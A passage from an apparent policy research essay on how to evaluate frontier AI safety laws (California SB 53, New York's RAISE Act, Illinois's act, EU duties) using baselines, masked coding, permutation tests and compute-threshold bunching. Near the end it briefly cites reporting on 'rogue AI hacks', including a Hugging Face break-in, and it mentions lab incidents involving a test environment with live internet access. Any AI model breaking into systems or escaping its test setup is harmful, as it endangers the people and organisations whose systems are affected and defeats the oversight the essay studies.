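**There is no agreed measure of harm.** In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer used the same instruments and units, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a faulty audit. But two honest AI auditors might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until auditors usually agree, a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate, and a second audit would not reliably expose a dishonest first one.

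The lack of a measure also weakens the case for planning duties. In Stavins and Miller's model, these duties are most cost-effective when companies vary widely, the risk is hard to measure and its extent uncertain, and ordinary rules would demand too much information from the regulator. Most of these conditions fit frontier AI. But Bennear needed plants' reports of their toxic releases, in pounds, to show that the duties worked. The model therefore favors planning duties most in the conditions where researchers would find it hardest to tell whether they had worked.

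**AI technology changes fast.** A developer may release several models in the time it takes to complete one audit, whereas a meat plant can use much the same safety plan for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry, and recommends flexible standards under public oversight.

Existing standards don't yet solve this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the latest revision of established guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lets auditors certify that management processes exist without examining whether staff understand their systems. At the higher levels of a newer standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, auditors have deep access for months and examine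 the systems as well as the company's procedures.

**Regulators know less than the companies they regulate.** This was true to some extent in every industry described here, but a safety inspector can recognise an unguarded machine without knowing how to build one. Some failures at frontier developers are just as easy to recognise. An inspector with a checklist could have caught the live internet connection behind Anthropic's four incidents by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. Inspectors could also check whether a test log predates a release. Judging the quality of the tests requires much rarer skills.

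The evidence therefore applies best to simple facts that an outsider can verify on site, and poorly to judgements about whether a model is safe.

### Disclosure first, or binding rules and inspection

Supporters of a light approach point out that little is known about how to control these risks. If a legislature wrote detailed technical rules today, it might require tests that are useless in a year and take developers' time away from better ones. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They prefer planning duties, which they compare to a dog's leash because it allows movement while someone keeps hold of it.

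Disclosure can also help regulators write stricter rules later. Once several developers have published how they test for weapons risks, a regulator can see which methods are common, which are missing and what a reasonable minimum might be. Legislatures have found disclosure requirements easier to pass than stricter rules, as with SB 53.

The opposing argument is that a law that waits for evidence may come too late, since the harm it is meant to prevent could be catastrophic and might happen only once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing binding rules gradually. At first, companies would notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, with plans for testing and security, and eventually they might need approval, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches already do.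 The paper argues that sharing an assessment would add little work, because developers plan such expensive projects carefully anyway.

That argument is more persuasive for notification than for approval. An official who has to approve a training run must decide whether the assessment is right, which requires expertise that regulators lack. Without it, they may approve everything or delay projects for no good reason. Experience with air pollution standards also suggests that a binding rule can have little effect if the people who write it misjudge what companies already do.

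Both sides can cite the Gujarat experiment. It did not tighten the pollution limits or raise the penalties, yet pollution fell after the regulator began to receive more accurate information. This suggests that better checking can achieve a good deal without a stricter standard. But the plants already had a legal limit, and the regulator could shut down those that greatly exceeded it.

Under SB 53, developers set their own limits, so even an honest auditor would find few violations by a developer with a vague framework. Inspection would probably change conduct more in California if the law also set a few minimum requirements that an inspector could check without judging the science, such as finishing the promised tests before a release and running dangerous evaluations on computers with no internet access.

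## A study plan for the laws that take effect in 2027

California has not adopted minimum requirements of this kind, but the duties that it and other jurisdictions have adopted start on several dates. A researcher who begins now can record what frontier developers do before the next duties apply. Almost nobody collected such a baseline for New York City's hiring law.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
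| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's rules on model reports and incidents; California's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's safety frameworks and yearly audits |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for Illinois's first state report on incidents |

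From January 2027, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois, according to the act's text from the Illinois General Assembly. A company that files one has accepted that the law covers it. If the agency publishes the list of filers, researchers will have a denominator for calculating compliance rates, which they never had for Local Law 144.

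### What to do before 1 January

Researchers should save every current framework, voluntary policy, model report and EU training-data summary this month, because developers replace their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026. Researchers should also publish a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each document, so that others can confirm nobody altered it later.

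December 2026 is a late baseline for the California and New York laws because developers have known about them for a year or more. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Illinois bill had no action from April 2025 until May 2026, when senators amended it four times and both chambers passed it. A framework from April 2026 is so unlikely to reflect the Illinois law that it can serve as a baseline for it, and the three laws probably had little influence on frameworks from before September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53. Researchers can recover many of these older frameworks from public web archives.

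**Choose a few indicators and define change.** Two would be enough for a start:

- *Document:* the number of framework topics on which the developer makes a commitment an outsider could check, such as a number, a deadline or a named evaluator. SB 53 lists ten topics, and Illinois copied the list.
- *Practice:* the share of a developer's new models for which an outside evaluator confirms having tested the final version before its release.

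The researchers might count a rise of two topics as a change if it lasts for two rounds of measurement. For the practice indicator, they might require a rise of 25 percentage points over a year. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but the researchers have to pick them before they see the results.

Researchers should register the plan in a public registry, which stores it with a date they can't change. If they test 20 independent indicators at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and without a registered plan they could report only the indicator that produced it. The plan should also cover what happens if a law changes during the study. Wilson Sonsini considers Illinois's act more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two because of its audits. In New York, the new office that oversees the RAISE Act can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley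 notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Researchers should log the date of each new rule or court order as another possible cause of change.

Researchers should collect the same data on fixed dates. A reasonable schedule would be every three months from mid-December 2026 until at least March 2029. Illinois developers must publish an audit summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, so the first of these documents may not appear until late 2028. Each round should use the same search terms and search time, since a longer search finds more documents.

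**Coders should not know when each document was written.** A coder who expects the law to work may grade a 2027 framework more generously than a 2025 one. Someone other than the coders should remove dates, version numbers, model names and references to particular laws, then shuffle the documents. Two coders separately grade each document, then guess whether it dates from before or after 1 January 2027. If they guess right much more often than chance, the masking has failed and the researchers should report that.

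Simple agreement between the coders can flatter them. If each coder marks 80% of the items "yes", they would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. That is usable, but much less impressive than 90% sounds.

Researchers should commit to publishing their results even if they find no effect. If only studies that find an effect are published, legislators will overestimate what these laws do. A study that finds no effect should also report the smallest effect it could have detected, because a small study can easily miss a real one.

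### How little eight companies can prove

Suppose a researcher follows eight developers, four of which a law covers, and ranks all eight by how much their testing improved. A *permutation test* calculates how often such a result would arise if the law had no effect and somebody had handed out the label "covered" at random. The number of ways to choose four developers out of eight is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

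Only one of the 70 ways puts the four covered developers in the top four places. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the predicted direction, would then be 1/70, or 1.4%, the smallest possible.

The ranking has to be almost perfect to pass the usual 5% test. If an uncovered developer ranks fourth and the last covered one ranks fifth, the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. Any further mixing raises it to at least 4/70, or 5.7%. With two covered developers out of six, there are only 15 ways to assign the covered label, so even a perfect ranking gives a p-value of 1/15, or 6.7%, and cannot pass. If the law covers all eight developers, there is only one way to assign the label, so the p-value is always 1.

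Grading more documents does not solve this, because documents from one company resemble each other. OpenAI's six EU training-data summaries all received the same pair of grades, so grading all six adds little information beyond grading one. Adding indicators makes the problem worse, because a common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of indicators. With three indicators, the threshold is 1.67%, which 1/70 (about 1.43%) just meets. With four, it is 1.25%, which no result from eight developers can meet.

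Even a p-value of 1/70 would not show that the law caused the improvement. The law covers companies that are large and train the most powerful models, and such companies may improve faster even without it.

There may be no uncovered developers to use as a comparison group, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Researchers therefore need to make comparisons within each company.

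### Required and unrequired practices in the same company

A developer's unregulated work can serve as a control group for its regulated work. The best comparisons are between work with the same staff, costs and readers, such as the weapons-risk section of a model report, which the state laws cover, and the political-bias section, which they don't. Suppose that during 2027 the share of checkable statements rises by 30 percentage points in the weapons section and by 10 in the bias section. The 20-point difference is an estimate of the laws' effect on the report, since a new editor or a general wish for openness would probably have improved both sections.

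Comparing a required practice with an unrequired one within each developer takes fewer companies. If the law has no effect, each developer is as likely to improve more on the unrequired practice as on the required one. The chance that five developers all improve more on the required one is then (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. With four developers, the chance is 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The calculation assumes that developers act independently, which is doubtful because they copy each other's reports.

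Two things could distort the estimate. Managers might move people from testing for bias to testing for weapons risks, which would widen the gap between the two even though the company does no more testing than before. Or the law might lead a company to hire a better safety team that improves both kinds of testing, which would hide the law's effect. The researchers should therefore report the change in each practice as well as the difference.

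Some of Anthropic's recent voluntary practices are useful for this study. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act requires those figures. If the figures stop appearing in 2027 while the required reports grow longer, the laws may have drawn effort away from voluntary disclosure. If the figures become more detailed as the reports grow longer, something other than the legal duty is probably driving both changes.

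### Staggered dates

The EU's August 2027 deadline allows a cleaner comparison because the same company already has to publish training-data summaries for its newer models but has until then to publish them for its older ones. If the deadline affects when companies publish, summaries for older models should cluster shortly before it, with no similar increase for newer models. Microsoft has already published about a dozen summaries for its older models, which weakens the test for Microsoft but not for other companies.

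This comparison can only detect a change in documents, because the developers collected most of the training data for these models years ago. Some developers may withdraw an old model instead of documenting it. The researchers should record when each model leaves the market, or withdrawals will look like missing summaries.

Illinois's audits allow a comparison between audited and unaudited duties under the same law. The auditor checks the section of the act that covers frameworks, model reports and summaries of internal risks, but not the section that requires developers to report incidents. If developers become more punctual with the audited duties in 2028 but not with incident reports, the audit is a plausible cause. The two sets of duties overlap somewhat, since a framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

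Whistleblower rules also take effect at different times. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has banned retaliation since October 2026 and requires anonymous reporting channels from January 2027, with the same thresholds as California. But California already has both rules, so a developer that complies there may not need to change anything.

### Computing-power thresholds

A legal limit can lead companies to stop just short of it. Economists look for *bunching*, an excess of cases just below the limit. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, for instance, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that French firms cluster just below that size. The basic calculation is

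excess = cases observed just below the limit − cases expected there

Researchers can estimate how many models to expect just below and just above the limit of 10^26 operations from the trend further away on both sides. Suppose the trend predicts nine models trained with 0.9 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations and nine with 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^26, but researchers find 16 in the lower range and two in the upper. The seven extra models below the limit match the seven missing above it, which suggests that developers cut seven training runs short to stay outside the law.

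There are too few frontier AI models to do this convincingly. *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (Silberman and Craig, 2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that only about ten models will be above the limit by 2026.

**Why a model may fall below the limit.** On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the explanation was algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more out of each operation. If a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations one year and new methods tripled efficiency, an equally capable model would need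 only 10^26 the next. It would no longer be above the limit, even though nobody had tried to avoid the law.

Anthropic's figures look more like efficiency than avoidance. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than the limit. A company trying to escape the law would have had reason to stop just under it, at, say, 0.95 × 10^26, since more computing generally makes a better model. Anthropic would also have gained little from avoidance, because it already publishes a framework for SB 53. This doesn't rule out avoidance for any single model. A record showing that managers shortened a planned training run after September 2025 would be much stronger evidence of avoidance than the run's final computing total.

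The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which models the law covers. Kaplan wrote "most" without listing the models. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in their initial training, but in a reply to backslashN he said he now thinks most of them probably fell below the limit. A researcher who relied on the earlier guess could have accused Anthropic of omitting reports that the law did not require.

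The frontier-model limit in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers computing operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes by the developer. A company that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in a model's original run and 0.3 × 10^26 in later training has therefore trained a frontier model. backslashN reports a clarification that Anthropic's figures include this later training, so they are at least roughly comparable with the legal count.

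Later training can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit that excluded later training would have treated them as nearly identical. However, SB 53 does not specify whether to count the computing behind a large model that a developer uses to generate training data for a smaller one.

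Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. But most of the law's duties apply only to that company's frontier models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish a report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | New or substantially modified frontier models |
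| Send the state summaries of internal risks | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models; voluntary for others |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Any foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) |

A company can therefore be fully covered and still not have to report on its newest model, so researchers can also compare the company's own models above and below the limit. If the developer tests and documents both equally well, the limit probably doesn't determine its conduct. If its reports become much less detailed just below the limit, the law probably explains the difference. Models far above the limit tend to be more capable and deserve more testing anyway, so the researchers should compare models of similar capability, and they need the developer's computing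 figures to do it.

Researchers could also compare developers above and below the revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report at release, but the California Legislature set civil penalties only for the large ones. If small developers publish just as reliably, the penalties may not be the reason developers publish. A company that passes $500 million in revenue in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027, so researchers could also study its reporting before and after the change.

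The limit may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January whether to update these definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be among the decisions California still faces. If legislators lower the limit, models between the old and new values would become newly regulated, and a researcher who had been grading them since 2026 would have a baseline for them.

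### What each result would justify

| Finding | Conclusion it would justify | What only a regulator could add |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks gain checkable commitments after January 2027, but testing before release stays the same | The laws changed documents; there is no sign yet of changed conduct | Test logs and the minutes of release decisions |
| At least five developers all improve more on required practices than on unrequired ones, starting near a deadline | A law probably changed the required practices, though the models may be no safer | Budgets and staffing for both kinds of work |
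| Required and unrequired practices improve equally | A common cause, such as the incidents of 2026, is likely; the law may have helped both | Internal messages that give the reasons for each change |
| Summaries for older models cluster just before August 2027 | The EU deadline caused those documents | The accuracy of the summaries |
| Audited duties improve in 2028 and unaudited ones do not | The audits probably had an effect beyond that of the written duties | The dates when developers discovered and reported each incident |
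| Many models sit just below 10^26 operations, with a gap just above | Developers are probably avoiding the law | Planned and actual computing for each training run |
| Reported incidents rise | None, without a measure of how hard developers looked | How many records each developer searched |
| Nothing changes | The laws added little to existing practice, if the study could have detected a change; otherwise none | Changes that companies kept secret |

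Researchers should keep their own list of incidents rather than rely on the official totals. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The best-known incident of 2026 may therefore be missing from the state's first yearly count.

Most of the data in the last column will stay confidential because Illinois, like California, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. Illinois's agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of each audit, although the act also protects any unredacted copy they obtain. Replacing the companies' names with letters would do little to conceal their identities, since anyone who follows the industry could probably identify five developers by the dates of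 their incidents.

A state could instead run the registered analysis on its own files and publish only the result. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and the analysis would do that without releasing a company's records. The state should also disclose which conclusions depend on evidence it can't publish, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic. For the Illinois audits, the state would have to agree to the analysis before January 2028 and start recording the dates of incidents and reports in 2027. Without a year of unaudited data, it would have nothing to compare the audited years with.
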